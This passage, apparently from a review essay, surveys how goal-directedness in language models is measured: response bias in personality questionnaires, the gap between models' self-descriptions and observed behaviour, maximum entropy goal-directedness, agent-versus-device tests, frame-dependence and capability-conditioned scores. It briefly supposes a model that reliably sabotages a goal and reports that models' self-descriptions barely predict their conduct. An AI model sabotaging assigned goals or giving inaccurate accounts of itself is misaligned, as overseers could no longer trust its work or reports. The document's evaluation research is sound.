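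This follows from the equation for a single answer. If a group of models differs only in bias and answers ten forward-keyed items, all 45 pairs of items will correlate positively, and alpha will be high. If five of the items are reverse-keyed and their answers are flipped before scoring, as is standard, a bias that raises scores on the forward-keyed items lowers scores on the other five. The 20 pairs with the same keying still correlate positively, but the 25 pairs with opposite keying correlate negatively, so the average correlation is slightly below zero and alpha is negative.

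The researchers checked several other explanations. The relationship held in all ten ways they tried of presenting the items, including reversing the order of the answer options for every item. It was about equally strong in models above and below 7.5 billion parameters. Reverse-keyed items often contain negation, which language models often handle badly, but leaving out the negated items of the Big Five questionnaire made almost no difference.

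Profiles also changed with the choice of items. Meyer and colleagues scored each model once on its forward-keyed items and once on its reverse-keyed items, then averaged the resulting bias over all instruments that had enough of both. The bias was 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open models. The choice of items alone could therefore make a model look more or less neurotic or reckless.

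### Choosing between gambles

Most tests of goal-directedness are behavioural, so this study's behavioural tasks are its most relevant part. Three of the 24 risk instruments used choices between gambles. In these tasks, the position or label of the risky option plays the role that keying plays in a questionnaire. A respondent who likes risk should choose the risky gamble whether it is labelled A or B. One who simply prefers the label B will look risk-seeking when B is the risky gamble and cautious when A is.

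The models did no better on these tasks than on the questionnaires. Apparent reliability again depended on how evenly the risky option alternated between labels, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task. Meyer and colleagues conclude that behavioural tasks are also subject to response bias and may even be more sensitive to it.

The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The average bias was 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality ones, but most of the risk instruments were questionnaires too, so this isn't a clean comparison of tasks with self-reports. In one gambling task, the position of the risky option also coincided with whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that treated risk differently for gains and losses would therefore have appeared to have a position bias.

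These were also single choices that a model made from a written description, and its choices didn't affect what it saw next. Some tasks were sequential, but in those the researchers gave the models histories of human choices. This is quite different from a task in which an agent has to take dozens of steps and deal with the consequences of its mistakes.

### One component behind 45 questionnaires

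Unrelated questionnaires may measure something in common besides response bias in the narrow sense, a preference for one end of the scale. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality and values to anxiety and mindfulness. They calculated one score per model and questionnaire, using weights derived from the models' own answers, and looked for the combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. This single component explained 47.1% of the variation and correlated at more than 0.5 in absolute value with scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires.

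To find out what the component was, the researchers compared the models' normal answers with their answers when asked to respond as a typical human. On some items, the models disagreed with each other much less when responding as a typical human. A score built from those items correlated at 0.86 with the component. Three psychology students, who didn't know the hypothesis, also rated 300 items on properties such as how much they concerned inner life and how socially desirable agreeing would be. Models that scored high on the component tended to agree more with statements about inner life and less with socially desirable ones.

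The researchers read the component partly as a readiness to claim experiences, but the six properties they rated together accounted for only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to it. The ratings also didn't include the direction of keying, so it is unclear how much of the component is the bias that Meyer and colleagues describe. The component can't be only a general tendency to agree, because that should make all items correlate with it in the same direction, and some of the strongest correlations were negative.

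Models from the same developer sometimes scored very differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 13.1 points on a component where all 50 models spanned 18.4, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro differed by 11.8. Subtracting a fixed amount for each developer would therefore have failed as a correction even between closely related models. A questionnaire about determination or persistence would probably have the same problem, since many of its items would ask a model what it wants or how it feels when it fails.

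### A questionnaire written for language models

Human questionnaires may work poorly on language models because they include questions that don't apply to a model, such as whether it enjoys parties. Contreras (2026) tested this possibility in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 new items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to agree or disagree with, about half of them reverse-keyed. The other 60 described a situation and asked the model to choose what it would do. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

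The resulting questionnaire was good by the usual internal standards. Its statements grouped into five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor, and the factors replicated nearly identically across the first and second halves of the data. But a conventional confirmatory analysis fitted poorly (CFI of 0.53), and Contreras relies on the replication instead.

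The models' scores were also very stable between the two halves. This seems to conflict with *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that models' questionnaire scores varied more between repetitions than people's did and shifted when the items were reworded. Part of the explanation may be that Contreras averaged each score over fifteen runs, which removes most of the random variation but would not remove the effect of wording.

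Contreras then compared the scores with behaviour. Each model answered 20 ordinary user requests five times, and 151 people rated a sample of the 2,500 answers on the same five traits. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but raters judged it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

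Poor ratings alone can't explain why the models' self-descriptions mostly failed to match the human ratings. Three language models that rated the same answers agreed moderately with the people, at 0.51. The human ratings were reliable enough that accurate self-descriptions could have correlated with them at 0.55 to 0.78. Raters were most consistent about guardedness, yet its correlation with self-description was −0.14. Only verbosity showed some agreement, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be due to chance. Contreras points out that the 20 requests may not have drawn out every trait equally well.

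Response bias probably doesn't explain most of this result. Most factors had reasonably balanced items and small gaps between forward- and reverse-keyed items, though boldness and verbosity had few reversed items left. So a questionnaire can use relevant content, keep bias fairly small and give repeatable scores, yet still predict very little about what models do. Even changing the format within the questionnaire altered the result. The statements and the described situations were supposed to cover the same tendencies, but they ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −0.07.

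On responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only at 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) in a single test, so it needs replication. If it holds up, testers who check models' self-descriptions against ratings by other language models would find more agreement than they would with human raters.

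### The case for reliable personality scores

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They report that personality scores are reliable and valid for some models under specific prompts, especially for larger models with instruction tuning. They tested 18 models with the same 300-item questionnaire that Meyer and colleagues later used, a second Big Five questionnaire with 44 items, and eleven tests of related characteristics. They counted a trait as valid for a model only if its score was internally consistent, agreed with the second questionnaire, was clearly less related to other traits, and was related to outside measures about as strongly as in people. According to Contreras's summary, the two questionnaires correlated at roughly 0.80 to 0.90 in the largest instruction-tuned models. *CAPE* (2025),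 a later study of how earlier conversation affects the answers, describes the reliability and validity of these questionnaires in language models as already demonstrated.

Response bias does not fully answer this. The 300-item questionnaire has nearly equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, so a general tendency to agree would largely cancel out of the scores and make them less reliable. The models must have been responding at least partly to the items' content.

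However, the two sides studied different kinds of variation. Serapio-García and colleagues gave each model the questionnaires 1,250 times, combining 50 short self-descriptions ("I like to remodel homes") with different instructions and answer formats. They calculated reliability and validity separately for each model across those 1,250 versions. High values mean that a model's answers vary coherently as the prompt changes, most plausibly because it plays each character consistently. Meyer and colleagues compared the default answers of 56 models with each other. A model can be very good at playing characters and still have a bias that shifts all its answers relative to another model's, because reliability within a model doesn't measure such differences in intercept.

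The evidence on behaviour divides in the same way. Serapio-García and colleagues used 104 adjectives to instruct a model to show more or less of a trait, and found that this changed both its questionnaire scores and the social media posts it wrote. That is good evidence that models follow such instructions across tasks, but it doesn't show whether two models with different default scores will behave differently without them, which is what Contreras tested.

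Some disagreement remains even about personas. Sühr and colleagues used similar self-descriptions and obtained acceptable alphas, but found no five-factor structure. They suggest that the longer questionnaire may work better, or that Google's PaLM models, which Serapio-García and colleagues tested, may be better at simulating human personalities. Serapio-García and colleagues examined the factor structure only in an exploratory analysis. Whichever side is right, the favourable results support comparisons between prompts within one model, but give little support to the comparisons between models that a ranking of developers or releases requires.

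### From questionnaires to tests of goal pursuit

Task scores measure behaviour rather than self-report. An agent on a grid has to reach the goal square, which it can't do by agreeing with everything. If it always answers "up", it will soon run into a wall. When the correct action keeps changing, a preference for one action mostly lowers the score and does little to make the agent look goal-directed. Arghal and colleagues' reflected and rotated grids also work much like reverse-keyed items, because the move that leads to the goal changes from right to left while any preference for "right" stays the same. The gap between self-report and behaviour is, if anything, a reason to prefer behavioural tests.

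The danger is greater when a test offers a choice between two options, such as continuing or stopping. Suppose the option that serves the goal always comes first, and one model picks it 80% of the time while another picks it 70% of the time. When the tester swaps the order, the first model picks it only 40% of the time, and the second still picks it 70% of the time. Averaged over both orders, the first model scores 60% and the second 70%, so the original ranking was wrong. The first model's preference for whichever option came first had added 20 percentage points to its original score.

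Such preferences still exist in recent models and outside personality tests. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong biases towards "yes" or "no" on a logic task, including in reasoning models, and the direction depended on the model. According to the paper, testers can often remove such biases by calibration. One method is to estimate how likely a model is to give each answer when the question has no content, then correct its real answers accordingly.

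Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire but less so between questionnaires and tasks, so a correction of this kind has to come from the test it will be applied to. They propose reversing the answer scale on half of the items without changing their content, which would take less work but which nobody had yet tried. The equivalent for a test of goal pursuit is to swap the labels and positions of the options on half of the tasks and report the two halves separately.

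Swapping labels won't help if a test only asks a model what it would do. In Contreras's study, the models' choices in described situations didn't even rank them in the same order as their answers to direct statements. A test that describes a collapsed tower and offers "rebuild" and "stop" as options may therefore rank models differently from one in which they have to rebuild the tower.

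## Can predicting behaviour from a goal put every system on one scale?

If any existing measure can put different kinds of systems on one scale, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is a natural candidate. It looks more general than a questionnaire or a set of tasks. MacDermott and colleagues defined it for anything that makes choices in an environment, such as a mouse, a reinforcement-learning agent or a language model. Its zero and unit come from probability theory, so they don't depend on which tasks a test developer wrote.

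### Computing MEG for a mouse

A mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. It sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. How goal-directed is a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time?

The tester first chooses a decision variable, here the mouse's move, and a target variable, here whether the mouse gets the cheese. The tester then proposes a utility function on the target, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

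The next step is to predict how a mouse with this goal would behave. It would be too strict to assume that it always succeeds, since a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that a mouse could achieve, and for each one they take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. The resulting policies are "soft-optimal", which means that they choose better actions more often but not always. For a single decision they have the form

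π_β(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all actions

The value of an action is the mouse's expected utility after taking it. When there are several decisions in a row, this expectation assumes that the later choices are soft-optimal too. The rationality parameter is β. When β = 0, the policy is completely random; when β is very large, it almost always takes the best action; and when β is negative, the worst action is the most likely.

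Finally, the tester finds the β that best predicts the mouse's behaviour and subtracts the score of a random prediction:

MEG = max over β of the expected sum, over all decisions, of [ln π_β(action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

For the 80% mouse, the best β is ln 2 (about 0.69), because the soft-optimal policy then moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, as the mouse does. The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this policy is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Under a coin flip it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal, so its average log probability is 0 and its MEG is 0.69.

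A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues consider this reasonable, since such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they mention the option of giving negative scores to systems that do worse than chance. Anyone comparing models would probably want this, because otherwise a model that reliably sabotages a goal gets the same score as one that reliably pursues it.

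The tester can also estimate MEG from a sample of runs. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, which is true for a fixed β but not when the tester picks the β that best fits those same runs. A mouse that moves at random has a true MEG of 0, but if it happens to go towards the cheese in seven trials out of ten, its estimated MEG is 0.08. The estimate is never negative, so these errors don't cancel, and a system with fewer runs tends to look slightly more goal-directed.

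### With a known goal, MEG is average utility on another scale

MacDermott and colleagues find the best β by gradient ascent, which starts from some value and repeatedly moves uphill. They show that the slope at any β is the system's average utility minus that of the soft-optimal policy with that β. Every system has a score of zero at β = 0, and from there the slope depends on the system's behaviour only through its average utility. Two systems with the same average utility therefore have the same curve and reach the same maximum, however differently they behave.

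If the environment and the utility function are fixed, MEG depends only on a system's average utility, and it ranks systems that do better than chance in the same order as their average utility. A model that merely reads a text map more accurately will therefore have a higher MEG. For anyone who doesn't count competence as part of goal-directedness, capability is then a source of non-invariance, which is the problem that Everitt and colleagues' GD is meant to solve.

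MEG with a known goal corrects raw utility for how easy it is to do well by accident. This correction explains most of the results in CliffWorld, the environment where MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms.

### CliffWorld

CliffWorld is a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff between them along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its chosen action would. The agent gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else.

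The first experiment used policies that made a random move with probability ε and the best move otherwise. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, MEG for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and it was close to zero for higher values of ε.

MacDermott and colleagues also computed a version of MEG for cases where the goal is unknown. It takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, which they represented with a small neural network. For the same policies, this version fell from 26.1 to 2.9. The known-goal score also fell, but at ε = 0.1 the unknown-goal score was more than ten times higher. Random moves near the cliff are heavily penalised, which presumably lowers the average reward and therefore the known-goal score, while the search can find another utility function that fits the behaviour better.

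In the second experiment every policy was optimal and only the size of the goal varied:

| Goal squares | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A perfect agent's MEG was about half as high with four goal squares as with one, although it rose slightly between three squares and four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is large, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. They interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that behaviour gives for a goal-directed policy over a random one. This is a sensible measure, but it depends on the environment as well as the agent, so comparing one model's MEG in an easy environment with another's in a hard one doesn't support any conclusion about the models.

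The unknown-goal scores stayed high because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's behaviour better than the actual reward does.

In the first row of the table, a search over a very flexible class of utility functions scored only 34.3, against 37.8 for the environment's own reward, though it should do at least about as well. The search can get stuck before it finds the best utility function, and MacDermott and colleagues say that it guarantees only a lower bound. If one model scores 30 and another 34 on unknown-goal MEG, the second may just have a goal that was easier to find.

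### More actions, higher scores

MEG does handle the arbitrary scale of utility correctly, since rescaling the utility function leaves the score unchanged. A simpler method would plug the utility function into the soft-optimal formula with β fixed at 1. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, the average log probability would then be −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, so the mouse would appear more goal-directed even though its behaviour was the same. MEG avoids this because the tester refits β, and the best β halves when the utilities double.

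However, the score depends on the number of available actions. Its maximum is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of actions. An agent that walks down a winding corridor in six moves, each with four possible directions and only one right one, can score up to 6 × ln 4 = 8.3. If the harness instead lets the agent pick its destination from a menu of four, the maximum is ln 4 = 1.4, even though the agent ends up in the same place.

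An obvious remedy is to divide each score by its maximum. This works for perfect agents with a single best policy, who then score 1 in both cases, but not for anyone else. Take an agent that picks the one rewarded action 80% of the time and spreads its other choices evenly. With two actions it scores 0.19, as the mouse did. With four, the calculation is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 3) − ln(1/4) = 0.67

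Dividing the scores by their maxima of 0.69 and 1.39 gives normalised scores of 0.28 and 0.48. The same success rate still gives a much higher score when there are more wrong actions. With a hundred actions, the normalised score would be 0.69.

Someone might reply that this is as it should be, because picking the right action from four is more impressive than picking it from two. Perhaps equally goal-directed agents should have the same rationality parameter, not the same success rate. If the rewarded action is worth 1 and the others 0, a β of ln 4 produces a success rate of 80% with two actions and 57% with four. The normalised scores then differ in the opposite direction:

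| What the two agents share | Success rate, two and four actions | MEG | MEG / maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% and 80% | 0.19 and 0.67 | 0.28 and 0.48 |
| Rationality parameter | 80% and 57% | 0.19 and 0.23 | 0.28 and 0.17 |

Before choosing a correction for the number of actions, a tester has to define what makes two agents with different options equally goal-directed, which the formula for MEG doesn't specify. The number of actions can differ greatly, since an agent on a grid has four moves while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands.

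### Which variables count

MEG depends heavily on the choice of target. Suppose a language model is told to go to a red square half of the time and a blue square the other half, and always obeys. If the target contains only the colour of the square it reaches, the model's MEG is 0, because it reaches red and blue equally often. If the target also contains the instruction, its MEG is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that the target has to include the instruction for agents like this. A reinforcement-learning agent trained to go to the red square scores 0.69 with either target. A tester who used a target designed for a conventional reinforcement-learning agent on the language model would conclude that the obedient model had no goal.

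With a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, since one can always propose that the system wanted to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that it would not be very insightful to score a language model on the text it outputs. If any utility function over texts is allowed, some soft-optimal policy will match the model's output distribution exactly. MEG then equals its maximum minus the entropy of the text, so it measures only how predictable the model is. Lowering the sampling temperature would raise the score, and at temperature zero every model would get the maximum for its vocabulary and output length.

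A useful target lies between these extremes, such as the state of the environment after the model has acted. But if a system is pursuing something the tester didn't think to include, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of such evidence doesn't show that a system isn't goal-directed. The target's level of detail can also change the score. For example, a target that records only whether the mouse got the cheese can give a different score from one that records how much it ate.

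A system's score also depends on the situations in which the tester observes it. Imagine a start square with a room on either side, and two agents that walk straight to the goal in the left room but wander at random in the right room. The agents differ only in that one always turns left at the start and the other always turns right. The first can score close to the maximum and the second close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nearly identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores in this way. They suggest that testing behaviour after deliberate changes to the environment might help to distinguish real goals from those that only happen to fit the behaviour, but leave this to future work.

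A tester who has settled on the variables may still be unable to calculate MEG. The calculation requires running other policies in the environment and measuring what happens, so logs of a deployed model aren't enough. MacDermott and colleagues expect that the computation may be intractable in large environments, and their own experiments used a grid of 40 squares. Nobody can work out the value of every possible action at every step for a model that browses websites or maintains a large program.

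### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal's predictions of behaviour with chance. Orseau and colleagues had earlier compared such predictions with those of the best explanation that doesn't involve a goal. Their test estimates the probability that a system is an agent and not a device.

In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device was a rule that chose the next move from two facts, the kind of cell in front of the triangle and its last move. With 24 possible combinations and four moves, there are more than 10^14 such rules. An agent had one of four goals, the balloons, and moved towards it with some rate of error. The researchers averaged over all rules and over all goals and error rates to find how likely each hypothesis made the observed path. With equal prior probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

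P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

They reported each likelihood as a negative logarithm, so the smaller number is the better explanation:

| Path | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
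| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Comparing systems with devices gives Orseau and colleagues' method an advantage over MEG. A triangle that follows walls is far from random, and a tester using MEG who allowed enough utility functions could find one that fits its path. Their method correctly treats the triangle as a simple reflex. It can also identify a goal in a very complicated system, such as their example, the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win" describes its behaviour briefly.

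The resulting probability measures how strongly the evidence favours the agent hypothesis, not how goal-directed the system is. The triangle that took a detour needed 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, yet the odds that it was an agent were about 98,000 to 1, compared with about 900 to 1 for the triangle that went straight to its balloon, because the longer path provided more evidence. With enough steps, almost any system that fits one hypothesis better than the other will end up with a probability near 0 or 1, so comparing these probabilities is a poor way to tell which of two systems is more goal-directed.

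The answer also depends on which agents and devices the tester considers. In one run, the triangle seemed to head for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. When agents could have only one goal, the device explanation scored much better (64.5 against 92.1, where lower is better). When the researchers allowed agents to switch goals, the agent explanation of the same path scored 30.3, much better than the device explanation. To use the test on language models, somebody would have to choose a class of devices that produce text, and the richer that class, the fewer models would count as agents. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective and say that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

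### Is there a fact to measure?

A mathematical result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) suggests that better tests won't remove this dependence on the observer if they measure only behaviour. In the paper, an observer describes a system by attributing to it a goal and beliefs about its surroundings. Every system behaves optimally given some such pair of goal and beliefs. For every deterministic system, there is also a pair for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. To construct this pair, the observer supposes the system believes that any deviation from its actual behaviour will permanently ruin its chances of success.

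McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues. It rules out a test based on optimality alone, but it still allows preferring some attributions to others. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the trivial attribution would often be useful for explaining a real agent. Preferring another one needs a further basis, such as a penalty on complicated goals, a limit on memory, or MacDermott and colleagues' restriction to certain target variables, and reasonable observers could choose differently. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, for example, check whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with having beliefs and acting optimally on them, rather than comparing predictions.

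In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard reject objective measurement, arguing that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their objections to MEG are weak. MEG is 0 whenever the system can't influence the target, as they concede in a footnote, yet they worry that it would count a mouse as pursuing cheese in a grid that has none, where wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. They add that 0 is then also the highest possible score, but this would matter only if scores were divided by the highest attainable score.

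Their point about the granularity of goals is much stronger. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food? Adding one more condition to a goal gives a different goal, and there is no general way to tell which of the two a system has. The choice can decide which of two systems is more goal-directed. Suppose that there are three doors, with cheddar behind one, brie behind another and nothing behind the third. Mouse A picks cheddar 70% of the time, brie 10% and the empty door 20%. Mouse B picks cheddar and brie half of the time each. Their MEG scores are:

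| Proposed goal | Mouse A | Mouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheddar | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Any cheese | 0.04 | 0.41 |

The CliffWorld results show that the granularity of a goal can affect the score. With four goal squares, the same policy scored 18.9 for reaching any of them and 35.4 for a narrower goal that the search found.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG's causal models describe a single agent. They imagine two mice that move simultaneously, each responding to the other's choice. The causal graph then contains a loop, and the usual calculation doesn't work. Game theory can handle such cases, but the tester has to assume that the mice either cooperate or compete, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The behaviour can also be hard to interpret, since a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. A tester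 can avoid the loop by fixing the second mouse's behaviour and treating it as part of the environment. That seems a fair way to compare several systems, but the scores will be relative to that partner and may change with a different one.

### Reference frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues generalise the objection in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that deciding whether a system has each of these four properties requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. Together, the four choices form a reference frame.

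The boundary is the easiest to apply to current AI systems, where the system could be the neural network alone or the network with its random number generator, tools and harness. Abel and colleagues cite work by Jiang showing that even the optimal policy can change with the boundary. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count as adaptation, because a fixed policy responds to its inputs but always in the same way.

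For goals, Abel and colleagues use an old result about inferring rewards from behaviour: a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have that as its goal. An observer needs an extra principle to exclude such cases, and they name maximum entropy as one. On their view, MEG still depends on the choice of a frame because it is part of one.

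The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues say they have neither a precise definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame. Calling the choices "arbitrary" seems too strong, because some boundaries are far more useful than others for predicting what a system will do. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing frames, but it could give each system a different frame. In the three-door example, using it would mean treating B as a mouse that wants any cheese and A as one that mainly wants cheddar, so their scores would no longer be for the same goal.

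Other researchers reject the starting point. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The paper instead looks for a condition in the system itself. It distinguishes three ordered classes of information processing and proposes that only systems capable of the highest class can have genuine agency. Such a condition could exclude some systems without a debate about their goals. But meeting a necessary condition doesn't establish that a system is an agent, and the condition wouldn't rank two language models that both meet it.

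### Could a standard fix the frame?

A practical reply is that measurement often involves a convention. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h has a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. We can still measure speed, because people agree on a frame and compare speeds within it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes the same approach to agents, presenting its claims as "comparative under matched choices" of what counts as outside the system, which states the observer distinguishes, how far ahead the observer looks, and which policy maintains the system.

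A standard for MEG would have to specify the boundary of the system, the environment and its starting states, the available actions, the target variables, the permitted utility functions and the number of runs. For unknown goals, it would also have to fix the search procedure, since a longer search can find a higher score.

With such a standard, two laboratories testing the same model would get the same number apart from sampling error. It would also support a limited factual claim, that the pursuit of a certain goal predicts one system's behaviour in a certain environment better than another's. People who disagree about whether language models really have goals could still agree on this claim. Even Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that testers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

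The analogy with speed fails when someone wants to convert between frames. Adding 100 to one of the passenger's speeds gives the other, so anyone who knows one can work out the other. No such rule converts a MEG score for the goal of getting cheddar into a score for the goal of getting any cheese, and the two mice swap ranks between the two goals. If one regulator adopted the first goal and another the second, each would have a consistent ranking, but neither could convert its scores into the other's.

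A standard also wouldn't establish measurement invariance, because it fixes the test procedure but not how goal-directedness is related to the score in each group of systems. If one family of models is worse at reading text maps, its models will collect less utility in a grid and have a lower MEG, even if every laboratory follows the protocol exactly. The lower score would count as lower goal-directedness only if the standard's definition included map reading. The definition could include it, but a threshold based on the score would then partly regulate map reading.

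Finally, a frame that lists the possible goals in advance can miss the ones that matter most for safety. Arghal and colleagues' model took detours to pick up useless keys. With only the goal square as a target, MEG would count those detours as lost utility, much like random errors. Adding keys to the target would reveal the pattern, but only a tester who already thought keys might matter would add them.

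A more cautious way to use conventions is to compute scores in several defensible frames and rank two systems only if their order is the same in every frame. Mouse A and mouse B would then remain unranked, while a mouse that always chose cheddar would rank above A under both goals. Many pairs of real systems might be incomparable, as Perrier warned, but the remaining rankings wouldn't depend on one committee's choice of frame.

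## What besides goal-directedness separates language models from different developers?

MEG with a known goal gives a higher score to a model that reads maps better, even if it tries no harder to reach the goal square. Models from different developers differ in many such abilities, and results on long tasks mix ability with effort. *ReplicationBench* (2025) tested seven language models on replicating astrophysics papers and attributed the differences between them partly to persistence and partly to skill at long tasks. The best agent's median running time was more than 12 times the worst agent's. This may reflect persistence, but an agent could also run for a long time because it is slow or keeps making and correcting mistakes.

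### Comparing a model with its own abilities

Capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD) is a direct attempt to take ability out of the score. Everitt and colleagues compare a model's result with the result it would get by using its abilities in full:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-use result − random result)

Each result is an average over many runs. A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that fully uses its abilities scores 1. A score below 0 means the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the tester underestimated its abilities.

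Nobody can observe the full-use result, so the researchers estimate it from subtasks. In the Information Gathering task, a model is given three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It may measure each block any number of times, but the readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for one reading, 0.4 cm for the average of four, and 0.2 cm for the average of sixteen.

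In the matching subtask, the same model estimates the height of a single block. The researchers record its errors and use them in a simulation. They add one of the recorded errors to each true block height from a real run, pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and calculate the true height of a tower made from them. The average over 10,000 repetitions is the full-use result. Picking two blocks at random gives the random result.

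The other three tasks work the same way but have more parts. In Cognitive Effort, the model is given the block heights and must divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible. The subtasks test how many divisions it can generate, how accurately it works out their heights, and whether it picks the best division. In Plan and Execute, the model must also build the towers, while the environment replaces its actions with random ones 20% of the time and inserts irrelevant Wikipedia passages just as often. The Combined task hides the heights again, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

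### Eight models in the spring of 2025

Everitt and colleagues tested three models each from Google and OpenAI and two from Anthropic, with 30 runs for every task, subtask and number of blocks. No model appeared to be fully goal-directed on Information Gathering or the Combined task, usually because the models took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the researchers couldn't be certain either model fell short. Several models reached full goal-directedness on Cognitive Effort.

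The Plan and Execute results show how goal-directedness differs from ordinary performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers when that was the whole task. When building the towers was the last step of a larger task, they did it no better than the other models, so their goal-directedness was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not solve the larger task perfectly either, but they built the towers as well there as in isolation, so their goal-directedness was very high.

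Such shortfalls might occur because models get worse as a conversation gets longer. To test this, the researchers led models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the undivided task, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. But the researchers ran this test only on the Gemini models, and one of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse in some of the longer conversations. The lower GD of the two OpenAI models on Plan and Execute might therefore partly reflect trouble with long conversations.

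Everitt and colleagues also tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's effort by telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks, but even the encouraged model stayed well below the result expected from full use of its abilities. It is unclear whether the same prompts would affect a GPT or Claude model by the same amount. If they wouldn't, the choice of prompt would favour some developers' models over others.

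These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared model generations on a set of planning tasks, and GPT-3.5, one of the eight models with GD scores, solved none of them. In the paper's main test of 360 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best conventional planning program solved 234. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that recent models can produce valid plans for puzzles with up to 477 blocks, whereas the main GD tasks had at most five. Nobody seems to have published GD scores for 2026 models.

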